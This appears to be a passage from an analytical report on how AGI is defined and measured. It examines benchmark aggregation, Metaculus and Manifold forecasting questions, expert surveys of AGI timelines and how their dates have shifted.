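Each area's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for finding rules, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 did not earn two of the four points for finding rules or the one for adapting to feedback.

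The paper scores only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Infobae was still citing GPT-5's 57% after Astra came out, but that score doesn't show how the best AI of late 2026 would do. People are particularly likely to dispute GPT-5's zero for memory storage now that AI products can save files about their users. Infobae objects that storing data is different from learning from experience.

The paper similarly argues that workarounds, such as feeding a model a huge transcript or letting it search a database, can hide its lack of a lasting memory. A new employee who reread all her email before answering each question might give good answers, but she would get slower every month. The opposing view is that a client who gets the right answer has no reason to care how the system remembered it. That may be true for a test of work, but a test of human abilities needs a rule on whether transcripts and database searches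 count as memory.

Aguilera Briones lists this among the choices that established psychological theory doesn't settle, along with how to adapt human tests for a machine, how much weight to give each area and how to combine the results. The weights alone can change the total a lot. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20% instead, it would score 74%.

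The paper concedes most of this. It weights all areas equally to reward breadth, but accepts that other weights could be reasonable. It also acknowledges that its tasks suit English speakers. A score of 100%, it concedes, describes someone highly proficient in every area, which is more than a college degree guarantees. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower, so the threshold is stricter than the definition's wording suggests.

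Graders could still use this definition in 2040, because it describes abilities and lets them choose the best tests available at the time. But two graders who chose different tests could give the same system different totals. A forecaster would have to name the graders in advance and say what kinds of memory the system may use.

### The same machine can pass and fail

The paper warns that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, and recommends publishing all ten scores alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues against using the average, because strength in one area can make up for the near absence of another.

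Two hypothetical systems are scored out of 100 in each area, with a pass mark of 75. The uneven system scores 95 in nine areas but only 10 in memory storage. It can write an excellent legal brief but forgets the client by the next morning. The even system scores 78 in every area.

| Way of combining the ten scores | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 86.5, pass | 78, pass |
| Geometric mean | 76, pass | 78, pass |
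| Harmonic mean | 51, fail | 78, pass |
| Minimum | 10, fail | 78, pass |

The uneven system has the better average and is the only one that can fail. All four rows come from one formula:

combined score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the area scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at −1 and approaches the lowest score as p falls further.

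Fourati applied this to GPT-5. By his figures, its arithmetic mean is 58%, its geometric mean is 16% and its harmonic mean is 0%. He proposes averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The geometric mean of any set that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. If he had chosen a number a thousand times smaller, the 16% would have been 8%. His combined figure of 24% also depends partly on that choice. He notes that the 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, but other systems soon did far better on that test, so the match may be a coincidence.

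His main point holds despite these problems. Averages work fairly well for people because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who reasons well usually has a decent memory too. AI systems' abilities are much more uneven, so an average is a poorer guide to their weakest areas.

The ten-area definition, as written, requires an average of 100%, which a system can reach only by scoring 100% in every area. At that threshold, testing the average is equivalent to testing the lowest score. But if a forecaster settles for 90% or 95% because a perfect score seems too fragile a target, a system can pass on its average despite a serious weakness in one area.

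Using the average score defines AGI as a machine with a large total amount of human ability, while using the minimum defines it as a machine that lacks no important human ability. The phrase "cognitive versatility" suggests something closer to the second definition, as does the hope that an AGI could take over an unfamiliar job without special help. But a strict minimum would give a deaf adult a very low overall score because of her auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. The minimum could apply only to essential areas, but someone would then have to decide which ones are essential.

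### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) proposed a third way to judge a system with uneven abilities, by counting the tasks it does well enough. The framework rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from its performance, as the AGI Society notes. A "competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The "expert" and "virtuoso" levels require the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper placed ChatGPT at the lowest level, "emerging" AGI, for systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.

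If each of the ten areas counts as one task and 75 is the median skilled adult's score, the uneven system above is a competent AGI, because it passes nine of the ten. The scale is useful for describing a system that is general but mediocre. However, it doesn't include a set of tasks, and "most" is as imprecise here as it is in OpenAI's Charter. People could still use the labels in 2040 if they wrote a test first.

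### A judge who chooses the task on the day

In January 2026, AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which has no fixed tasks (Ng, 2026, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*). A judge designs several days of work for either an AI or a skilled professional. The worker has a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. The judge might train the worker as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback as it goes. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

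The name refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. Ng thinks Turing's test rewards the wrong skill. In the Loebner Prize, a contest based on it, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges. He also argues that developers end up tuning their models to any test they can see in advance, which they can't do if the judge invents the work on the day of the test.

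This design combines much of what is good about the other two kinds of test. It produces work that people can judge, but the AI has to learn the job first and remember days later what its trainer said. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage would have been a serious handicap here, whereas each GDPval task starts afresh.

But one job is a small sample of what people can do. An AI that can learn 80% of the jobs a judge might choose has an 80% chance of passing one trial and an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing ten trials with unrelated jobs. Setting the number of trials therefore means deciding how many weaknesses an AGI may have, as does choosing between the average and the minimum. Ng doesn't specify the number of trials, how to choose judges or how to compare the AI with the professional.

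His test would be the easiest of these to run in 2040, since it has no old questions to leak and no files to preserve. The judge could pick a job that exists that year and hire a person who does it well. Because the judge would make those choices in 2040, the result is hard to forecast today. People who bet on it would be betting partly on how demanding the judge will be, unless they agree now on who appoints the judges, how many jobs the AI must learn and how many it may fail.

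## What do the best-known AGI forecasting questions ask, and how have their dates moved?

Two of the most widely quoted AGI forecasts come from Metaculus questions, each asking when a single AI system will pass a short list of specific tests. The tests were fixed years ago, unlike Ng's, in which a judge would invent a task on the day, and one of them is a video game from 1984. In late October 2026, the median date on Metaculus was September 2027 for the easier list and November 2030 for the harder one. These dates are forecasts of when a system will pass the listed tests, so their relevance to AGI depends on what the tests are and who checks the results.

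### The tests for "weakly general" AI

The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020. It requires one system that can pass four tests.

The first is a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". That medal required fooling the judges in a typed conversation, and nobody won it before the contest ended. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* notes that judges in a March 2025 experiment took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, so AI has probably reached this level. But with the contest gone, someone has to decide which experiments are similar enough to count.

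The question's next requirement is a score of at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande, on which people score above 90%. Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The boiler wouldn't go through the door because it was too narrow", the word "it" means the door, but it would mean the boiler if "narrow" were changed to "bulky". A program needs some grasp of boilers and doors to get both versions right.

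The third test is the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The system has to work from images of the exam pages and match the 75th percentile of students, which was 600 out of 800 in 2016. Its training data can include at most nine SAT exams, plus other mathematics problems that are arguably distinct from them.

The last task is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer searches a pyramid for keys and treasure. The system must learn the game using only the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The game is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because a player has to make a long series of exact moves before scoring any points. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program practised each game for about 38 days and still scored zero on this one.

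A single unified system must meet all four, so four specialist programs behind one menu would not qualify. Unified means that the system can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it is doing while it plays.

The question can resolve through a public demonstration or through a confident, credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The question resolves to the date when the system and its abilities were first publicly described, even if the ruling comes later.

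### Was only the Atari game left?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who studies AI, wrote on X that AI had met three of the four tests and only the Atari game remained. According to his list, reported in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT.

These are three models, and the question requires one. This is not a very serious problem, because a newer model can generally do what an older one from the same company could. GPT-4.5 or a successor might well pass all three tests, but someone would have to show that it does.

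Mollick's choice of GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas looks wrong. In OpenAI's 2020 paper, GPT-3 scored close to 90% on the original schemas but only 77.7% on the harder WinoGrande set, the question's example. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande. Later models have very likely passed 90%, but Mollick would need to cite a score from one of them to support his case.

The SAT claim is right about ability, but it is doubtful that the criterion has been met, because it also limits how many exams can be in the training data. OpenAI reported a mathematics score of 700 for GPT-4 in 2023, far above 600. But practice exams are all over the internet, and companies train large models on much of the internet, so a leading model has probably been trained on more than nine. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't check. A developer could remove the exams and train again, but that would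 cost a great deal of money to demonstrate an ability that nobody doubts.

Blockchain.News says that independent confirmation varies from test to test. It also describes the requirement as "75% SAT performance", which differs from the 75th percentile because a student can answer 75% of the questions correctly without outscoring 75% of the other students.

GPT-6 Astra has made the game look like much less of an obstacle than it did in February. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than a typical person. It also finished *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in about 24 hours using 3,336 tool calls, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

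Neither result would satisfy the question. The ARC games don't advance until the player acts, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps. In the *Portal* experiment, an enthusiast called CozyBlaze paused the game while Astra thought and gave it the character's position as well as screenshots. The pauses may be acceptable, since the 100 hours could refer to time in the game, but the position data breaks the rule about visual input. It is also unclear what would count as "learning" *Montezuma's Revenge*, since the game dates from 1984 and the model has presumably read several walkthroughs of it.

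A leading system of late 2026 probably has the ability that each of the four tests measures, but nobody has shown a single system passing all four under the stated conditions. One of those conditions may be impossible to verify.

### The harder question adds a robot

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) also asks for a single unified system and uses the same sort of resolution procedure. Its four tests are more demanding:

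- **A two-hour adversarial Turing test.** Participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine.
- **Building a model car.** With suitable robotic hardware and the printed instructions, the system assembles a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
- **Broad knowledge.** It averages 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects ranging from law to virology, and gets at least 75% in every subject.
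- **Programming.** It solves 90% of the interview-level problems in a collection called APPS on its first attempt.

The model car is the only requirement that tests physical skill. An AI that could do every office job would still fail if it could not control a pair of hands well enough to fit small plastic parts together. That makes the question too strict for someone whose idea of AGI covers only mental work. Someone who thinks a general intelligence should be able to act in the physical world could object that building one model car is a very small sample of physical tasks.

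*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) reports errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked in the knowledge test. If enough of the official answers are wrong, a virologist who answered every question correctly would score below the required 75%, and a system that passed might have learned the mistakes. The person ruling on the forecasting question would then have to choose between the published answer key and the correct answers.

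### How the dates moved

The date that people usually quote is the median of the community's forecasts. Saved copies of the Metaculus pages give these medians:

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | – |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 (31st and 9th) | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
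| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The December 2024 figure is from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and Longterm Wiki preserved the March 2026 figure.

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, although AI was improving quickly. In March 2026, Mollick pointed out that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out (Blockchain.News, *Weak AGI Criteria Debate*, 2026). In the three months to October, however, the weak median moved almost a year earlier and the general AI median about two years earlier. Neither question had resolved.

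### Why the weak date slipped while AI improved

Much of the slip in forecast dates may come simply from time passing without AGI arriving. If a bus is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 8:00 and 9:00, the median arrival time is 8:30. If it hasn't arrived by 8:30, the median moves to 8:45, even though nothing has slowed the bus.

The same thing happens to a forecast when the event fails to occur. In August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates puts about 36% before 26 July 2026. If forecasters had since removed all of that 36% and changed nothing else, the median would have moved to about July 2029. If they had removed only half, because some people never update and the question can still resolve with an earlier date, it would have moved to about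 the end of May 2028. The actual median, August 2028, lies between the two, so the passage of time could explain the shift even if forecasters became no more pessimistic about AI.

The general AI question supports this reading, because its median moved only three months later over almost the same period. A widespread loss of confidence in AI should have pushed both dates back, whereas time passing without the event happening has a larger effect on a question with a lot of probability on the near future.

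A second possibility is that people overlooked the detailed requirements at first and gradually discovered them. Some knew of them by March 2025, when a trader on Manifold was betting against weak AGI that year because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. The median date slipped by six months between August and October 2025. Mollick's post publicised the Atari game only in February 2026, so it can't have started the move, though it may have prolonged it.

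The Atari game alone also doesn't seem hard enough to explain the main question's dates of 2027 and 2028. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes, a much tighter limit than the main question's 100 hours. In 2025 its 61 forecasters gave a median of 29 January 2026. This small group may have disagreed with the much larger crowd on the main question. But if they were roughly right about the game, the crowd's later dates must reflect something else, such as the SAT limit or doubts about whether anyone would run the tests.

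Those doubts are reasonable. Playing an Atari game with the required kind of input wouldn't help a developer sell subscriptions, and the Loebner Prize, which held Turing tests, no longer exists. Developers could resolve the question with a credible statement, but they have little reason to study its wording before they issue a press release. These obstacles can explain why the question stays open, but they explain a change in the median less well, unless forecasters came to think in 2026 that a demonstration was less likely than they had assumed.

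Strict rulings could have the same effect. If forecasters expect the three-person panel to enforce the limit of nine SAT exams, they should choose much later dates or even put some probability on "never". If anything, the October distribution suggests the opposite. Its first quartile was 23 September 2026, about a month before the date of the copy, so more than a quarter of the probability was on dates already past. Some of that probably came from forecasters who hadn't updated their predictions. But a past date would also make sense to someone who thought Astra, released on 3 September, might eventually get a lenient ruling backdated to its launch.

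New participants can't account for much of the slip on their own. The number of forecasters rose from 1,674 in August 2025 to about 1,800. If all forecasts counted equally, the median would have moved by only about six months even if every newcomer had chosen a date after the old median. But Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a small group of active users could have moved it further.

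The reasons users posted are not much help. Metaculus lets people list "key factors" behind a forecast. In October 2025, the factor with the most votes on Anthony's question was a Chinese war over Taiwan, and another listed factor was an AI's admission to an art school in Vienna.

The later rebound is easier to explain, because forecasters apparently became more optimistic about AI itself. Both medians moved earlier after Astra's release, and the longer-range one moved further. The passage of time and the questions' detailed terms can't account for that pattern. Longterm Wiki says community dates usually shift earlier as AI advances.

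### The letter and the spirit of a question

The letter of a question is what its written criteria require, and its spirit is what people wanted to know when they asked it. Here the spirit is roughly "when will a machine be about as versatile as a person?" A machine could meet the criteria without being that versatile, or be that versatile and still fail some of the criteria.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a machine with all the relevant abilities will exist by 2030, but thinks that, if it does, there is only a 60% chance that anyone will have demonstrated it under the required conditions by then. She should give the question a 54% chance of resolving by 2030. Reporting this as "a 54% chance of AGI" would badly understate her confidence in the technology. Conversely, a company could make the question resolve yes by training a system specifically for the four tests, even if that system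 could do little else.

Forecasters who care about accuracy should predict whether the question's literal criteria will be met, because those criteria decide the score. But some forecasters don't read the criteria, and those who do may expect the panel to follow the question's intent in doubtful cases. The community median therefore mixes two kinds of forecast in unknown proportions.

A third Metaculus question hints that the mixture matters. It asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and in October 2026 the median answer from its 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, according to Metaculus. Taken at face value and counted from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI, which must be able to assemble a model Ferrari.

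Medians do not strictly add up like this, and different people answered each question. But the odd order makes sense if many forecasters judged the superintelligence question by its general intent and the general AI question by its exact criteria, including the robot requirement. It would be unwise to read these three dates as stages on a single timeline.

### Manifold's markets

Traders on Manifold can bet on AGI under several other sets of rules. The market most comparable to Metaculus is *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the harder Metaculus question and its criteria. Its expected date was 2036 in April 2026, while the Metaculus median was September 2032 in March.

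The gap may come from how the dates are calculated rather than from disagreement. Manifold reports the average of the possible dates, and a few very late ones raise an average without affecting the median. If 2029, 2032 and 2047 were equally likely, for example, the median would be 2032 and the average 2036. The Manifold market also had only 23 traders.

Other markets depend on someone's opinion instead of tests. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was based on the Metaculus question, whose median was then 18 October 2025, but it resolves yes only if industry experts agree that the milestone has been reached. It stood at 29% in March 2025. One commenter refused to bet because they considered "industry experts" biased. The trader who bet no because of the Atari game risked losing even if no AI met that requirement, since the experts might never have heard of it.

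Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends on its creator's judgment of whether the first system to satisfy the harder question feels general enough to call AGI. The creator worries that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new abilities for itself, could pass. In April 2026, the market's probability that the question would prove too weak was 76%. Seven traders are too few to show a consensus, but the worry is sound, because none of the question's four tests checks whether a system can learn a new job over several weeks.

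A newer market, *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, defines AGI as a score above 95% on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. Forecasters predict which of a list of events will happen before AGI, including an announcement by OpenAI that it has achieved AGI in the sense relevant to its Microsoft contract. This test is broader than the Metaculus lists and doesn't require a robot. But its threshold is lower than the 100% in the published definition, so a system with a serious weakness in one area could pass, possibly well before any system meets the paper's definition.

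### The chance by 2040

The third quartiles are more informative about 2040 than the medians. In the October 2026 copy, Metaculus put the third quartile at 1 November 2029 for weakly general AI and at October 2036 for general AI. Forecasters therefore gave each question at least a 75% chance of being met by the end of 2040.

The exact figures depend on the shape of the distribution after those dates. For general AI, the probability that it has not yet arrived halves from 50% to 25% in the six years between the median and the third quartile. If that probability kept halving every six years, the chance of general AI by 2040 would be about 85%. With a longer tail, it might be 80%. For weakly general AI, 90% or more seems a fair estimate.

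The figure for general AI used to be lower. In August 2025 its third quartile was December 2041, which implies slightly less than a 75% chance by the end of 2040. By the end of that October the quartile had moved to June 2045, which implies roughly a two-in-three chance. Saying that "forecasters give AGI by 2040 an 80% chance" would therefore have been wrong a year earlier. Even now it is accurate only if readers understand that "AGI" here includes building the car, and that someone has to show it can be done.

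## How likely do experts think AGI by 2040 is, and how much depends on the wording?

Most expert surveys imply a chance of AGI by 2040 of about 12% to 45%, depending on the survey and the wording, compared with roughly 80% on Metaculus's harder question. Part of this spread reflects how the questions are worded more than what experts believe about AI. In 2023, researchers thought machines were about three times as likely to be able to do every task by 2040 as to be able to do every job, although these are nearly the same event. But better wording would not remove all the disagreement, because some forecasters now think AI may be able to automate all office work before 2028.

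### Four surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents have to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and assume that science continues without major disruption. They also have to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone uses them for it.

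*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 21% replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which was widened to six conferences and journals. The newest results came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Invitations for that survey went to 19,874 addresses and brought 2,052 replies, of which the researchers analysed 1,580, according to a Hungarian news report, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

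The last two columns show when the combined forecast reaches 50%:

| Survey | Participants | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 700 | – | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The dates for the 32 narrower tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average. These results are compatible, because a small change in the expected pace of progress can add up over decades. But they may also show that people don't hold firm views about dates so far away.

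The results also depend on who answers. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences the survey drew on. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, 2042 is too late to represent the whole field. The answers also predate GPT-5.

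HLMI differs slightly from what most people mean by AGI. Like Metaculus's harder question, it requires physical skill, but it doesn't require a single general system, so many specialised machines would qualify if together they could do everything.

A bet on HLMI in 2040 would also be hard to settle, because the definition is about what machines could do, whether or not anyone has put them to work. The word "every" is another problem, because a single task that machines couldn't do, such as tuning harpsichords, would delay HLMI. A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), avoided this by setting the threshold at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. It drew those tasks from an American database of occupations and compared machines with the median person paid to do each one.

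### Every task or every job

The surveys also ask when labour will be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 researchers put this 69 years after HLMI, and in the 2024 survey the gap was still 56 years. The two should arrive at about the same time, because an occupation consists largely of tasks. If machines can do everything an electrician does, it is hard to see what would stop them from doing the electrician's job.

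Different people answered the two questions, so this result could arise without anyone contradicting themselves. In 2023, 1,714 participants gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for full automation.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but they offer several possible explanations, including the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, participants had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, so they already had a difficult case in mind. People who answered the HLMI question weren't asked these questions first, and may have pictured more typical tasks.

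Another possibility is that "occupations" made people think of physical work and "tasks" did not. The jobs participants named as the last that would be automated count somewhat against this. The largest group was in computing and mathematics, followed by science, health care, management and the arts. Apart from health care, few of these depend on manual skill.

The condition about disruption could also explain part of the gap, since only the HLMI question included it. Someone who expects a world war or a ban on AI would ignore that possibility when estimating when HLMI will arrive, but consider it when estimating when full automation will. By a rough calculation, though, this could explain the whole gap only if respondents saw about a 45% chance of a disruption that stopped AI for good, which seems too high. Some respondents may also have given the date when employers would actually replace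 all workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

Question order seems the most convincing of these explanations, but the surveys weren't designed to distinguish between them. People can accurately cite the same 2023 survey for 2040 probabilities that differ by a factor of about three, depending on which question they choose. The forecast for HLMI was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives about 36% by the end of 2040. The forecast for full automation was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which gives about 12%.

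### A year or a probability

Half the participants gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the event. The other half gave the probability that it would happen by each of several set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. If people had firm beliefs, the two methods would give the same answer.

In 2023, survey participants who gave years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2040, 17 years away. For those who gave probabilities, the 50% point was 2057, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues had seen the same effect in earlier surveys. They don't know which method is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

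So half of the sample gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The other half gave it perhaps 30%, judging from a curve that reaches 50% in 2057. The two halves differed only in the form of the question they were asked.

The published dates also depend on how the researchers combine the answers. They fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each participant's three answers, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. For example, a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent a participant's view that HLMI may never arrive.

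The curves matter most for the latest dates. If someone gives a 30% chance within 50 years, the date when the chance reaches 50% comes entirely from the curve. The 2116 figure for full automation is 93 years after the survey, so it is much less reliable than the 2047 figure for HLMI.

Averaging can hide what a typical participant thinks. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 30%, the average is 50%, even though two of the three consider it unlikely.

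### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A more recent set of forecasts is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a regular panel that includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

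- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by how people performed in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

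The forecast includes a 20% chance that AGI doesn't happen this century, which people could easily leave out by reporting that "experts expect AGI in 2050". The overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, when the forecast for AGI if it does happen this century reaches 62.5% (80% of 62.5% is 50%).

The same method gives a rough figure for 2040. If the chance is 25% by 2039 and rises steadily to 50% by 2050, it is about 27% by the end of 2040. Multiplying that by 80% gives about 22%.

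This is only an approximation, because multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. A panel of three shows how wrong the result can be:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2040, if before 2100 | AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Chloe | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **60%** | **24%** |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 48%, but the median panelist's forecast is 24%. The error comes from combining one person's answer with another's. The real panel may be more consistent than this one, with people who doubt AGI this century also expecting it late. Getting the right figure requires multiplying each panelist's own answers and then taking the median of the products.

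Even a correct median would hide a wide range of opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half the variation in the panel's 2025 forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel's one direct forecast for 2040 was about AI's effect on society. The question used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 in 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. That adds up to a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, compared with a roughly 22% chance of agreement that AGI exists.

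One of these figures is an average and the other is built from medians, which may explain part of the difference. The difference also makes sense if some experts think AI could transform society while still failing at a few occupations, or before most of the panel would call it AGI.

### "Most experts agree" as a criterion

A vote avoids many of the problems with fixed tests. Nobody has to guess in 2026 which exam will matter in 2040, and a panel can ignore a system that was trained for the test and can do little else. The result is also easy to check by counting the votes.

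But forecasting a panel's vote means predicting how the panelists will judge AI systems as well as what those systems will be able to do. No panelist will check a system against the best accountants, translators and town planners, so each will have to rely on a general impression. Those impressions can differ widely. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already existed, while another 24.3% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. The sample was small, but the respondents were all judging the same AI systems.

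Agreement could also come late. If a company releases a qualifying system in 2039 but takes three years to convince half the panel, a forecast of "AGI by 2040" comes true but a forecast of "most experts agree by 2040" does not. The opposite is also possible, if enthusiasm for a new model produces a majority that is lost when experts later change their minds.

A share of votes is also easy to confuse with a probability. A panelist who is certain that 40% of her colleagues will say AGI exists should predict a 40% share but a 0% chance of a majority. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after readers objected to how it had presented a different question, in which panelists had to predict one another's judgments. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the correction.

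The panel may also be gone by 2040, since the same page describes it as a three-year project. The verdict would then depend on who chose the new members, as with the expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

### The AI Futures Project and the automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress, but its best-known dates are for an automated coder, which is narrower than AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

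An AI can meet this condition without being able to fully replace a company's engineers. Suppose the engineers produce 100 units of software a month without AI, the AI produces 110 without them, and together they produce 300. If the company had to give up either the engineers or the AI, it would give up the engineers, so the AI qualifies as an automated coder. But firing the engineers would cut the company's output by nearly two-thirds. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore goes further than the definition requires when it describes an automated coder as "full automation of coding". An automated coder might also be unable to do anything except write software.

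In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. Until then the group had relied on time horizons, a measure from METR, which evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough.

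By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to forecast from how much AI speeds up engineers, though the switch barely changed their dates. They estimate how long each doubling of the gain in speed takes and extend the trend until the speed-up is large enough for an automated coder. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. One doubling brings it to 1, so they work twice as fast, and another brings it to 2, so they work three times as fast.

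In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. This forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their forecasts changed sharply in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

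This relies heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their models may contain errors. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

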